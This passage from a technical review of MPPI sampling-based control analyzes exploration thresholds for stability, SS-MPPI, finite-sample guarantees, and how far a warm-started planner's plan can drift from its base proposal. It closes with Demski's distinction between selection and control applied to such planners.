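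U = Γm − Λx, with Λ = (I − Γ)F

Here m is the shifted plan and Γ is the matrix version of 1 − κ. The machine follows x′ = Ax + Bu, where u is the first action of U, so the machine and the plan together form one linear system:

next x = (A − BE₀Λ)x + BE₀Γm

next m = −SΛx + SΓm

The matrix E₀ selects the first action, and S shifts the plan. The measured state enters the plan only through Λ, which grows with exploration. The exploration covariance therefore sets how strong the feedback is, though designers usually think of it as the width of a search.

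As exploration goes to zero at a fixed temperature, Γ approaches the identity matrix and Λ approaches zero. The planner then replays its old plan until only zeros are left, after which the machine runs without control. As exploration goes to infinity, Γ approaches zero, the old plan no longer affects the new one, and MPPI becomes exact MPC.

If the machine is exponentially unstable, the loop is unstable near the first limit and stable near the second. The loop's growth factors change continuously with the amount of exploration, so there must be a threshold in between. The theorem does not rule out further unstable settings above the lowest stable one, although Ito and colleagues found only one threshold for the pendulum they tested. If the machine is stable on its own, the loop is stable near both limits, and very little exploration worsens performance without causing divergence.

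Drawing more samples doesn't help below the threshold. A larger batch brings the weighted average closer to the infinite-sample update, but that update itself fails to stabilize the machine.

### The pendulum test

Ito and colleagues tested the prediction by balancing a pendulum upright on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and plans 20 steps ahead, with λ = 1. Without control, a small tilt grows by about 8 percent per step. For the linearized pendulum, the theoretical threshold is an exploration variance of 0.033, or a standard deviation of about 0.18 newtons of force on the cart.

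They then simulated the full nonlinear pendulum for 20 seconds from a tilt of about three degrees. They ran ten random seeds per setting and counted a run as a failure if the pendulum tilted more than 90 degrees. All ten runs failed with a variance of 0.032 or less, and none failed with a variance of 0.1 or more. The results were the same for 64, 256 and 1,024 samples, so using sixteen times as many samples did not make up for too little exploration.

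Changing the shape of the exploration did not remove the threshold either. CoVO-MPC, a variant that explores relatively more in directions where the cost is flat, used its samples more efficiently but raised the threshold tenfold, to 0.33. This is probably because it explores less in the steep directions, where this pendulum needs feedback.

### Why not simply explore more?

Exploring widely has a cost, because most of the samples then land where the cost is high and get almost no weight. Ito and colleagues prove that, with many samples, the effective sample size as a share of the batch is at most

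√(1 − κ₁²) × √(1 − κ₂²) × …

with one factor for each direction in the space of plans. The share reaches this limit only when the shifted plan is already optimal, so even a perfect warm start can't avoid the loss. If a plan has 20 directions and κ is 0.09 in all of them, the limit is 92 percent. If κ is 2/3 in all of them, it is 0.3 percent, or about three samples out of 1,200.

Adjusting the temperature doesn't resolve this, because κ depends only on the ratio of the exploration variance to λ. Raising both in proportion leaves the feedback and the limit unchanged, but it brings the effective sample size closer to the limit when the shifted plan is wrong, because the same error is fewer standard deviations wide when the noise is wider.

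For the pendulum, the conflict is mild. MPPI is stable above a variance of 0.033, and the limit on the effective sample size stays above half the batch up to 2.0, which leaves a wide range of good settings. The conflict becomes severe when one input has to stabilize two growing motions at once. Ito and colleagues calculated both quantities for a series of small linear systems with a horizon of ten steps:

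| Growth per step without control | Variance needed for stability | Largest effective share of the batch at that variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.6% |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 74.5% |
| 1.2 and 1.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.2% |
| 1.5 and 2 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.85% |
| 1.5 and 3 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.04% |

The required variance is very small for a fast-growing system because a slight change in the first action has a very large effect ten steps later. This makes the cost function so steep that even narrow noise gives a large κ. In the last row, only four samples in 10,000 are effective at the edge of stability. MPPI can still work with so few effective samples, as it did in the earlier runs with 1.5 out of 500, but its actions become noisier.

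### Computing part of the plan

As a remedy, Ito and colleagues propose Stabilizing Subspace MPPI (SS-MPPI), which samples only the later actions in the plan, using narrow noise. For each sample, it then calculates which values of the first few actions minimize the cost, given the later ones. The calculated actions respond fully to the measured state, as if their exploration were infinite, but they no longer reduce the effective sample size.

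The choice of which directions to calculate matters, because calculating those in which the cost is steepest can leave the system unstable. Ito and colleagues give an example with two independent parts and one input for each. One part grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and the other halves on its own, but the cost is about 50 times as steep in the input of the part that is already stable. Calculating the steeper direction therefore leaves the growing part uncontrolled, while calculating the other direction stabilizes the system.

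Calculating the first few actions works because each shift moves a calculated action toward the front of the plan or drops it, so it never enters the sampled part. If the shift fills the end of the plan with zeros, any sampled actions still in memory leave the plan within H steps. The designer increases the number of calculated actions until the linearized system is stable. One was enough for the pendulum, which then stayed upright at every variance tested, from 10⁻⁴ to 10.

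Ito and colleagues also made a simulated four-legged robot walk at a target speed of 0.5 meters per second for 12 seconds. MPPI and CoVO-MPC walked steadily only at variances from 1 upward. At variances up to 0.1 they stood still, except for one CoVO-MPC run that ended in a fall. SS-MPPI walked at every variance from 0.001 to 3 and steadily from 0.3 upward. At a variance of 1, the averages over five seeds were:

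| Planner | Distance, 1,024 samples | Largest pitch | Distance, 16 samples | Largest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 3.85 m | 4.7° | 2.56 m | 10.4° |
| CoVO-MPC | 4.01 m | 3.5° | 2.56 m | 9.3° |
| SS-MPPI | 4.68 m | 2.2° | 4.77 m | 5.0° |

Sampling still contributes to this result. When SS-MPPI calculated the first two actions as before but did no sampling, the robot covered only 2.54 meters and pitched by almost 17 degrees. When SS-MPPI calculated the entire plan, the robot covered 3.45 meters.

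The quadruped is weaker evidence for the theorem than the pendulum. According to the linearized model, a disturbance to the standing robot grows by only 0.13 percent per step, so it would take about 11 seconds to double. At low variance, the robot usually stood still, which isn't a sign of instability. Each run began with a plan of zeros, and a planner with narrow noise may never have found a gait. The result still confirms that a planner with little exploration stays close to the plan it carries.

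SS-MPPI also loses some of the advantages of sampling, because it needs a cost made of squared terms and has to estimate derivatives. It does this by changing each of the plan's 120 numbers slightly in both directions, which takes 241 extra rollouts per step. With 16 samples, that makes 257 rollouts, and the simulated robot still walked farther than it did under MPPI with 1,024. But each update took 29 milliseconds, longer than the 20-millisecond control period, while MPPI took 14. The simulator waited for each update to finish, so a real robot would need faster code or hardware. For nonlinear machines, the stability proof covers only a region around an equilibrium and assumes unlimited samples.

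### Guarantees with a finite number of samples

Real planners draw a limited number of samples at every step, which adds random errors to the loop. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, by Hyung-Jin Yoon and Hunmin Kim, analyzes this case for linear systems with random disturbances. It treats MPPI as an approximation of the exact controller. The approximation error combines sampling error with a bias toward the shifted plan, and this bias remains even with unlimited samples.

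If both are small enough, the exact controller's tendency to reduce deviations outweighs them. The expected deviation then shrinks exponentially to a floor set by the random disturbances, the remaining bias and occasional bad batches. The guarantee holds with high probability for any finite period the designer chooses. It can't hold forever, because Gaussian disturbances eventually push the machine out of any bounded region.

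Yoon and Kim require a low temperature to make the bias small enough. In the linear case, this is equivalent to Ito and colleagues' requirement of enough exploration, since κ depends only on the ratio between temperature and exploration. Yoon and Kim assume that the controller clips the plan to a bounded set, and they treat the plan's influence as a bounded error instead of tracking the plan as a changing state. They note that very narrow noise leaves the bias in place. When the requirement fails, their analysis, unlike the exploration threshold, cannot show whether the bias makes the machine diverge.

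Their simulations show the opposite failure, caused by too few samples. The test system has a position and a velocity, and its deviations do not grow exponentially on their own. With an exploration variance of 1, the deviations grew when the planner used 10 or 20 samples and barely shrank with 50. They shrank by about 6 percent per step with 200 samples and by about 25 percent with 10,000. A larger batch helps here because the loop would be stable with infinitely many samples, and small batches approximate it badly. A designer can therefore diagnose a diverging planner by trying a much larger batch. If the divergence stops, there were too few samples; if not, the exploration may be too narrow for the temperature.

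Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, extend the argument to nonlinear systems by making a strong assumption. They suppose that exact MPC already stabilizes the undisturbed machine, and that any two of its trajectories approach each other by at least a factor β per step. MPPI inherits this stability if the part of its error that grows with the deviation is small:

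c × L × (error in the action per unit of deviation) ≤ (1 − β)/2

where L is the machine's sensitivity to its input and c, which is at least 1, depends on how the proof measures distance. With β = 0.8 and c = L = 1, the action may be off by at most 0.1 for each unit of deviation.

The proof also requires the plan and the executed actions to stay bounded. These conditions suit a machine with smooth dynamics near one desired motion, but they do not fit a car that can pass a tree on either side, because trajectories that start on opposite sides of the dividing line move apart. Yoon and Kim call the result an inheritance theorem because it does not help find a stabilizing controller where none is known.

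Lei and colleagues instead remove the memory, sampling from a fixed distribution rather than around a plan carried over from the previous step. This lets them prove a result for nonlinear systems whose costs may have several local minima and sharp corners. The proof still requires a unique best plan at every state, bounded inputs, and a distribution that gives the neighborhood of the best plan a probability of at least p everywhere in the region of interest.

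The guarantee is called practical recurrence. From any bounded set of starting states, the machine reaches a small region around its target within a finite time, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. The designer must first make the horizon long enough, then the temperature low enough and finally the batch large enough. The machine may later leave the region, because the planner makes new random errors at every step and, over an unlimited time, one of them may be large enough to push it out.

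In their simulations of a four-link arm in a narrow passage, a distribution centered on a precomputed good plan gave smaller sampling errors than one centered on zero. A warm start is meant to supply such a center at every step, but it makes the distribution depend on the planner's history, so the proof no longer applies as it stands. The minimum probability p is also harder to guarantee when the center moves. Lei and colleagues' bound on the bias includes a term proportional to exp(−g/λ)/p, where g is a cost advantage of plans near the best one over plans farther away. If the carried-over plan passes a tree on the wrong side, p can be so small that the bound is useless unless g is many times λ.

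## How far can behavior drift from the base proposal?

A planner that centers each batch of samples on its last plan can drift far from its initial Gaussian. In MPPI, how far it drifts depends on which base distribution is used to compute the weights. If the base is fixed, the weights penalize distance from it wherever the planner draws its samples, which limits how far the plan can drift. If the base is recentered on the previous plan, each update penalizes only the latest change, so the plan can keep moving as long as the cost keeps falling.

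A plan with one action shows both cases. The cost of action u is (u − 10)², the base distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ is 8, which gives an update weight κ of 0.2. The planner revises the same action repeatedly, with enough samples to make random errors negligible. This example and all calculations below without a named source apply published update rules to a simple case and do not come from the papers.

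### The importance correction

When the proposal is centered on U and the base on B, MPPI can correct for the mismatch by adding λ(U − B)ᵀΣ⁻¹V to the cost of each sample. This correction comes from the ratio of the two densities. A sequence that comes up three times as often under the proposal as under the base should count only a third as much, so Williams and colleagues multiply its weight by that ratio:

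w(V) ∝ exp(−J(V)/λ) × p(V)/q(V)

Here p is the density of the base and q that of the proposal. For a single action, with the same variance σ² for both,

log(p/q) = −(v − B)²/(2σ²) + (v − U)²/(2σ²) = −(U − B)v/σ² + constant

The v² terms cancel, and the constant disappears when the planner normalizes the weights. The remaining term has the same effect as adding λ(U − B)v/σ² to each sample's cost, which is the correction for a single action.

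Suppose the proposal has moved to 7 while the base is still at 0. A sample at 8 has a cost of 4 and a sample at 5 has a cost of 25, so without the correction the sample at 8 gets about 14 times the weight. The correction adds 56v, which is 448 for the sample at 8 and 280 for the sample at 5. The sample at 5 then has the lower total, and its weight is nearly 100 million times that of the sample at 8. With unlimited samples, the plan returns to 2 in a single update. In a batch of 1,000, the lowest sample is at about 3.8, so the return takes a second update.

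The plan stays tied to the base proposal however many times the controller recenters its samples. Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, describe an algorithm that recenters its samples over several iterations, keeps the correction and shrinks Σ and λ by the same factor each time. They prove that, for smooth problems without constraints, the plan converges to the minimizer of the path cost plus a quadratic effort cost, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the noise variance. The weight of the effort cost, λΣ⁻¹, stays constant because Σ and λ shrink together. In the example, the effort cost is 4u², and the minimum of (u − 10)² + 4u² is at u = 2 however small the noise becomes.

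The two kinds of weights also respond differently to temperature. With the correction, a very high λ returns the plan to the base rather than to where the planner drew its samples, as Lee points out. Without it, a very high λ leaves the plan where it is. When Lei and colleagues centered the base on a precomputed good plan for a simulated arm, the resulting plan's error did not rise steadily with temperature. Low temperatures concentrated the target on the best plan, and high temperatures returned the average to the center of the base, which was the same plan.

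### Moving the base toward the plan

In the corrected weights, lowering λ makes the planner more selective among samples but also makes it cheaper to leave the base. To separate the two effects, Williams and colleagues center the base on α times the current plan, where the carry-over parameter α lies between 0 and 1. The correction for each sample then becomes

γ UᵀΣ⁻¹V, with γ = λ(1 − α)

At α = 0, the base describes the uncontrolled machine and pulls the plan toward zero commands. At α = 1, the correction vanishes, and the planner penalizes only the change from the previous plan. Williams and colleagues present intermediate values as a compromise between low effort and smoothness. Their pseudocode also uses α for a separate setting, the share of reset samples.

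In the example, one update changes the plan from m to

new m = 0.8αm + 2

The plan stops moving at m = 2/(1 − 0.8α):

| α | γ | Plan settles at | Distance from the original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 nats |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.3 | 5.6 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 25.5 nats |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 50 nats |

The final plan is much more sensitive to α near 1. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 moves the plan by 1.3 standard deviations, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 moves it by 2.9. A designer who chooses 0.9 as a mild departure from full carry-over (α = 1) therefore still gets a noticeable pull toward zero.

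The settled plan also minimizes (u − 10)² + (γ/2)u². So in the long run, γ acts as the penalty per nat of divergence between the plan and the original base, while λ still controls how selective the weights are. At α = 1, γ is zero. Each update still carries a penalty of λ per nat of change, but there is no penalty for keeping the changes made by earlier updates.

### When the previous plan is the prior

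Many current versions of MPPI leave out the density ratio. They weight each sample by exp(−J/λ) alone and center the samples on the shifted plan, which amounts to α = 1. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) present MPPI in this form, and Sacks and Boots use the same weights with an adjustable step size. *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026) repeatedly applies such an update around the current mean. Honda and Ito et al. explicitly use the previous plan as the prior.

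Other recent work keeps a fixed base. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) distinguishes a base centered on zero from a proposal centered on the current plan, although it also warm-starts from the shifted solution. Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *DR²-MPPI*, include the correction in a planner that avoids moving obstacles. To tell how far a controller can drift, one therefore has to look at its formula for the weights, not just whether it "uses MPPI with a warm start".

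Trevisan and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Biased-MPPI*, work out what a planner optimizes when it omits the ratio. They add λ log(p/q) to the cost, which cancels the ratio in the weights. The problem that the update solves is then to minimize

(average cost under Q) + λ · KL(Q‖sampling distribution)

The penalty now applies to distance from the planner's sampling distribution instead of the original base. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora deliberately accept the resulting bias so that they can sample from any mixture of sources. They draw most samples around the previous plan and take one from each of several simple controllers. In 50 simulated pendulum swing-ups with randomized model parameters, their planner had lower costs than both ordinary MPPI and a rule that switched between the same controllers. A bias toward the sampling distribution can therefore improve performance if that distribution includes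 good candidate plans.

Without the ratio, the designer can still keep the plan near the base proposal by penalizing distance from it in the cost. If the cost in the example also includes 4u², a planner with plain weights settles at 2, just like the planner with α = 0. Beklaryan and colleagues use both the ratio and an effort cost, so two terms in their planner favor small commands. However, an effort cost can only express closeness to a particular command, and if the base is a learned policy, closeness to it is harder to write as a cost. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* describes recent planners that add samples from such a policy to those around the plan. These samples let the planner return to the policy at every step, but with plain weights it does so only if they have lower costs.

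### Why small updates add up

At α = 1, the plan in the example moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 10 at every update. For each update, the table compares the divergence from the old proposal to the new one with the total distance from the original base.

| Updates | Plan | Divergence of the latest update | Sum of all updates so far | Distance from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 nats | 2.0 nats | 2.0 nats |
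| 2 | 3.6 | 1.28 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.34 | 5.0 | 22.6 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 0.04 | 5.5 | 39.8 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 0.0004 | 5.6 | 48.9 |

The KL divergences of the individual updates add up to about 5.6 nats, but the plan ends 50 nats from the base proposal because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between the distributions' centers.

The general rule follows directly. If all the proposals have the same covariance, an update of ε nats moves the center by √(2ε) standard deviations. T such updates in the same direction move it by T√(2ε), and half the square of this distance is

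T²ε

T updates of at most ε nats each can move the plan up to T²ε nats from the base. A hundred updates of 0.01 nats sum to 1 nat but can move the plan 100 nats from the base. When the updates differ in size, the square root of the maximum distance is the sum of their square roots. In the example, √2.00 + √1.28 + … = √50.

The rule gives the worst case, in which every update points the same way. If the directions were random and independent, the squared distances would add on average, and T updates would end about Tε nats from the base proposal. If the same change keeps lowering the cost, the updates share a direction and the drift is close to the worst case.

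Smaller updates slow the drift but don't reduce its final size. If the designer raises λ from 8 to 98, κ falls to 0.02, and the divergences of all the updates sum to only 0.5 nats. The plan still ends at 10, which is 50 nats from the base, but it needs about eleven times as many updates to get 90 percent of the way there.

On a fixed problem with exact updates, the sum of the divergences is at most the total reduction in free energy divided by λ, or 10 nats in the example. This follows from the inequality behind expectation-maximization, which Wang and colleagues connected to MPPI. It implies that each exact update lowers the free energy by at least λ for every nat of divergence between the old and new proposals. But by the rule for adding square roots, the final distance can be up to T times the sum. A small sum therefore shows that no update was large relative to the free energy it removed,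 but it is a poor guide to where the plan ended up.

### Carrying the whole distribution

MPPI usually carries only the mean of its result and resets the spread. Suppose it kept the whole reweighted distribution instead and used that as the next base. On a fixed cost, each update would multiply the density by exp(−J/λ) again, so after T updates the density would be proportional to

p(V) · exp(−TJ(V)/λ)

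A single update from the original base at temperature λ/T gives exactly this distribution. For a given total T, the order and number of updates make no difference. Lei and colleagues use the same family of distributions, with exponents from 0 to 2, to measure how hard it is to sample a target from its base.

In the example, the two ways of carrying the result give different plans from the second update on:

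| Updates | Mean only: plan | Whole distribution: plan | Whole distribution: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 0.20 |

Both plans approach 10, so carrying the whole distribution doesn't prevent drift either. It only slows the drift, because the distribution narrows as it moves, so each update changes the mean less. Resetting the spread restores the full step. After 20 updates, carrying the whole distribution is equivalent to one update at a temperature of 0.4. A single update from the original base would need a temperature of about 0.02 to get as far as the planner that carries only the mean.

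Carrying the whole distribution forward also preserves the alternatives in the base proposal, such as routes on both sides of a tree, while a Gaussian recentered on one side loses almost all information about the other. But a real planner can't store an arbitrary distribution, and fitting a Gaussian to it discards the second route anyway.

A planner that carries the whole distribution forward adapts slowly when the cost changes, because every earlier cost stays in the exponent with full weight. Suppose the best action jumps from 10 to −10 after 20 updates. This planner needs 20 more updates to bring its mean back to zero, while a planner that carries only the mean crosses zero on the fourth update. A controller that must track a changing cost therefore has a good reason to reset the spread, even though doing so weakens its tie to the base proposal.

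### How the tail limits the number of updates

The example above allows any number of updates, but in receding-horizon control each action leaves the plan after H updates. Whether this limits the drift depends on how the end of the plan is filled in after each shift.

A linear cost makes the effect easy to see because it has no minimum. Suppose the cost falls by g for every unit that an action increases. A plain-weight update then raises the action by the same amount every time:

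new m = m + δ, with δ = gσ²/λ

The divergence of one update is ε = δ²/(2σ²) nats per action. With a zero tail, each action enters the plan at 0 and has risen to Hδ when the machine executes it, so its divergence from zero is H²ε. In the race car example, H is 100. If δ is a tenth of a standard deviation, one update has a divergence of 0.005 nats, and the executed action is 10 standard deviations, or 50 nats, from zero. The divergence stays at 50 nats however long the car drives, because every later action also begins at zero.

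If the planner fills the end of the shifted plan by repeating the last action, the new action inherits every update the old one received. Starting from a plan of zeros, the first executed action is δ, the second is 2δ and the thousandth is 1,000δ. The thousandth action comes after 25 seconds at 40 updates per second, and it is 100 standard deviations, or 5,000 nats, from zero. The update rule doesn't limit this drift, although the machine's actuators eventually will.

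A carry-over parameter α below 1 limits drift regardless of how the planner fills the plan's tail, even if it repeats the last action. The update becomes new m = αm + δ, where δ is the move from one update, so an action can't rise above δ/(1 − α). At α = 0.9, that limit is 10δ, which has 100 times the divergence of a single update.

On the quadratic cost with κ = 0.2, the tail matters only for short horizons. With H = 5, the machine executes an action of 6.7 if the tail is zero, and its actions approach 10 if the tail is repeated. With H = 100, both tails give 10 to many decimal places because the plan reaches the optimum long before execution.

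### Divergence over a whole run

A different kind of growth occurs even in a planner with no memory. Suppose the actuators add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to each command, as Williams and colleagues assume. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the distributions of the machine's full sequence of actions under the planner and under the base is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual actions.

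In the example, if the same cost applies to every executed action, the planner with α = 0 executes actions that are each 2 nats from the base. Over ten seconds of driving at 40 actions per second, this adds up to 800 nats, the same total as for a planner that restarts from the base at every step. With α = 1 and a long horizon, each action is 50 nats from the base once the plan has settled, which adds up to 20,000 nats over ten seconds.

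Both totals grow in proportion to the length of the drive. They measure how easily an observer could tell the controlled machine from an uncontrolled one, and this evidence accumulates even if the actions never become more extreme. The T² rule concerns how many times each action is revised before execution. On a linear cost, doubling the number of revisions quadruples the divergence of every action.

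### Finite samples

With a limited batch, sampling error can make the plan drift even in directions that don't affect the cost. In such a direction, the weighted average of the samples differs from the old plan by a random amount with variance σ² divided by the effective sample size. With plain weights, nothing reverses this error later. If the effective sample size is 12, or one percent of a batch of 1,200, the variance after 100 updates is about 8.3σ². The action is then typically 2.9 standard deviations from its starting value, and the expected divergence is 4.2 nats. This divergence grows with T, not T², because the errors have no common direction. At α = 0.9, the pull toward zero keeps the typical error at about 0.7 standard deviations.

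The correction also has a cost in samples. When the plan is far from the base and the cost is nearly flat, the correction alone determines the weights. The effective share of the batch is then

exp(−2(1 − α)² × distance from the base in nats)

At 50 nats, the effective share is 37 percent for α = 0.9 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for α = 0, where one sample gets nearly all the weight. Long plans reach such distances with ordinary commands. If each of the race car's 200 numbers is half a standard deviation from zero, the plan is 25 nats from the base. The error bound of Lei and colleagues also grows as the effective share falls, in inverse proportion to its square root.

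This loss occurs when the plan is far from the target, which distance from the base doesn't always imply. At the settled plan for α = 0 in the example, the slope of the cost cancels the slope of the correction, and the effective share is 98 percent. A planner with α = 1 that starts at zero has an effective share of 3.5 percent for its first update, 12 percent for its second and 25 percent for its third. Its sampling improves as it leaves the base because it is approaching the optimum. Moving from the base to 9.9 in a single update would instead have an effective share of less than 10⁻²².

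### What a per-step bound promises

A limit of ε nats per update keeps each new plan close to the previous one. This helps keep motion smooth and prevents a single bad batch of samples from changing the plan completely. MPPI itself has no hard limit, only a penalty of λ per nat, and λ may vary. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora adjust it during operation, multiplying it by 0.9 when too many samples carry significant weight and by 1.2 when too few do.

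A per-step limit keeps the plan close to the base only if the number of updates is also limited, and the plan can then change only very slowly. To keep every executed action within 2 nats of zero over 100 updates with a zero tail, ε would have to be 0.0002 nats. The plan could then move only 0.02 standard deviations per update. The race car would need 50 updates, or 1.25 seconds, to change an action by one standard deviation, which is far too slow when it has just hit a hole in the track.

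Measuring the distance from the original base is more direct. At every step, the planner can calculate ½(U − B)ᵀΣ⁻¹(U − B) with B fixed and, if the result exceeds a limit D, shrink U − B until the result equals D. With a limit of 8 nats, the action in the example stops at 4. The plan can still move quickly within the permitted region, and neither the number of updates nor the tail rule affects the limit. However, the planner may have to reject a plan that it needs in an emergency.

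The meaning of such a limit depends on Σ. If Σ describes real actuator errors, the distance in nats measures how far the machine's behavior is from what those errors alone would produce. Homburger and colleagues stress that in many applications the noise is used only for exploration and is not part of the environment. In that case, the designer's choice of Σ sets both the width of the search and the scale on which drift is measured. An action of 2 is 2 nats from zero when the standard deviation is 1, but 200 nats when it is 0.1, although the machine does the same thing in both cases.

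Even a meaningful limit on how far the actions diverge from the base proposal doesn't limit their consequences equally well. Shifting a Gaussian by one standard deviation creates a divergence of only half a nat, but can make a one-in-a-million event nearly 90 times as likely. The dynamics can also amplify a small change. If a machine's deviations grow by 8 percent per step, like those of the pendulum that Ito and colleagues tested, an uncorrected disturbance is about 2,200 times as large after 100 steps. Near the point where a car must pass a tree on one side or the other, two plans that differ by a tenth of a standard deviation can take it past different sides. A designer who wants to keep the machine within certain states therefore has to limit those states in the cost function or in a separate safety check.

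## Is a warm-started planner selecting or controlling?

At each control step, a sampling-based planner generates many candidate sequences, scores them and returns one. Over a whole run, the same planner with a warm start acts as a feedback controller whose internal state is the plan. Researchers who study optimization in general call the first activity selection and the second control, but they disagree about whether these are two kinds of process or two ways of looking at one.

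### Annealing, missiles and chess

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things, selection and control. Its standard example of selection is simulated annealing, which constructs a candidate solution, measures its quality and then tries another. The algorithm can construct any candidate in its search space, testing one candidate doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters.

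A heat-seeking missile is the standard example of control. It reads its sensors, adjusts its course and flies only one path. Every adjustment changes where it can still go, and nobody can observe what would have happened on the other paths.

A chess program both selects and controls. Demski classes it as a controller because it has to play each game well and every move affects the result. But it selects each move by examining many possible continuations. Demski regards putting such a search inside a controller as the best known way to make one very powerful, although a thermostat controls a room without any search.

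A sampling-based planner has the same structure as the chess program, but the plan it carries from one search to the next complicates the comparison.

### Two planners that differ in one line

The pseudocode for standard MPPI in *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* shows how small the difference is. Once an update has turned the stored sequence M into M⁺ and the machine has executed the first action, the planner sets

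next M = Shift(M⁺)

Replacing this line with "next M = 0" gives a planner that restarts at every step. The two planners can use the same model, cost, temperature and number of samples. Their actions depend on different things:

restarting planner: action = f(state, random draws)

warm-started planner: action = f(state, M, random draws)

The restarting planner's past searches affect what it does next only through the machine's current state, which they helped bring about. It therefore fits Demski's description of selection inside a controller. In the warm-started planner, past searches also determine which options it examines next.

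### Applying Demski's criteria

Demski tries several ways to make the distinction precise and finds exceptions to most of them. The essay doesn't discuss sampling-based planners, so this section extends its criteria to them.

One possible difference between selection and control is feedback. A classical search gets a perfect evaluation of every option it tries, while a controller learns the full outcome only when it is too late to change it. The fewer resources each evaluation takes, the less a system has to rely on control. If an evaluation took infinite resources, a search would have to output one untested option, which Demski considers pure control. But feedback doesn't fully separate the two, because some searches have noisy feedback and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

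This criterion doesn't separate the two planners, because they score their candidates with the same rollouts. The trade-off behind it does show up in practice, since Kobayashi and Fukumoto kept more of the old plan when they could test fewer candidates. The tasks also differed, so this is weak evidence for Demski's argument that a system depends more on control when evaluations are scarce.

One reader of the essay objected that Demski has this backwards. The reader argued that engineers search when they can't calculate the right action, and that if the water in a Jacuzzi is too cold, they can turn the heater on. The SS-MPPI planner of Ito and colleagues does both. It calculates the first few actions, which the machine needs for stability, and searches for the rest.

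Demski also asks whether earlier choices change later ones. In both planners, an executed action does because it moves the machine, but a rollout doesn't because a simulated crash uses only computing time. Demski contrasts this with the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The slot machines never change, but Demski still classes the problem as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull.

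The planners differ in what they do with the part of the plan that the machine doesn't execute, which for the race car is 99 of 100 steps. The restarting planner deletes these steps, so its choice of plan affects the future only through the first action. The warm-started planner centers its next batch of samples on them, so they affect the future even if the car never executes them.

The clearest difference between the planners is that the restarting planner optimizes offline, while the warm-started planner optimizes online. An offline algorithm can produce poor results for millions of iterations as long as the last one is good, but an online algorithm has to perform acceptably all the time and cope with changing conditions. The restarting planner runs a series of short searches, each of which has to finish before the next command is due. The warm-started planner runs one long search and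 executes part of every intermediate result, so Wagener and colleagues analyze it as online learning, with a loss at every step.

Demski thinks the offline-online criterion is the best of these but still incomplete. Demski counts evolution by natural selection as a selection process, even though it looks more like an online algorithm.

The last criterion is internal structure. Calling something a selection process implies that it contains options, tries them and evaluates them, while calling it a controller implies only that it steers its surroundings effectively. The two planners run the same sampling and scoring code internally, but their outward behavior can be very different. In the one-dimensional example with κ = 0.2, the planner that repeats its last action stabilizes the machine, while the one that restarts from zero lets the machine's deviation grow by 4 percent per step.

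### A controller inside the search

Demski denies that local search blurs the line between selection and control, which suggests that a warm-started planner does not blur it either. A local search examines only small changes to its current solution, but every other option remains available. Demski likens the rule for choosing what to examine next to "a controller within a smart search", because each evaluation uses computing time and the search has to find a good solution quickly.

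On this view, a warm-started planner has three layers. The outer controller moves the machine, a search inside it finds the plan, and a small controller inside the search decides where to sample. This describes a planner well if it makes many updates for one measured state. The problem stays fixed during those updates, and if the local search goes badly, the planner can restart it from anywhere without moving the machine.

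The description works less well when the planner makes one update per control step, because options then disappear while the search is running. Suppose a barrier appears 40 control steps ahead of the race car, and the car needs 20 steps to steer around it. The local search needs 30 updates to find the swerve, and its intermediate plans bring the car no closer to safety. If the problem stayed fixed, the search would succeed on the 30th update. But the car is moving, so by then it is only ten steps from the barrier, and no swerve the planner could sample would avoid it.

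The second difficulty is that the objective can depend on the choices the search makes along the way, a case Demski sets aside as uninteresting. This happens all the time in receding-horizon control, because the cost of a candidate depends on the measured state, which depends on the actions the machine took from earlier plans. For example, if an early plan steers the car slightly left of a tree, the left route becomes shorter and scores better in the next batch, so the search has changed its own objective by moving the car.

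The layers also share settings. Ito and colleagues show that the exploration covariance, which sets the width of the search, also sets the strength of the feedback. If the search were a separate component inside the controller, narrowing it could reduce accuracy but not stability.

Demski's reply therefore holds within one control step, but whether it holds across steps depends on how fast the search converges compared with how fast the car's situation changes. With an update weight of 2/3, the race car's planner closes 90 percent of the gap to the best plan in less than a meter of driving at 10 meters per second, and the situation has usually changed little by then. With a weight of 0.09, the car travels more than 6 meters before the planner closes the same share of the gap. We can treat each plan as the result of a nearly finished search in the first case, but in the second the searching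 and driving are one process.

Planning research has long dealt with this overlap. Sven Koenig's *Agent-Centered Search* (1996) distinguishes situated search, which takes place in the world, from "search-in-memory", which takes place inside the computer, and studies methods that interleave the two. An agent that acts early can gather information and only has to plan for the situations that arise. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, by Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, analyzes agents that start acting before their search finishes because waiting would use up the time they have left.

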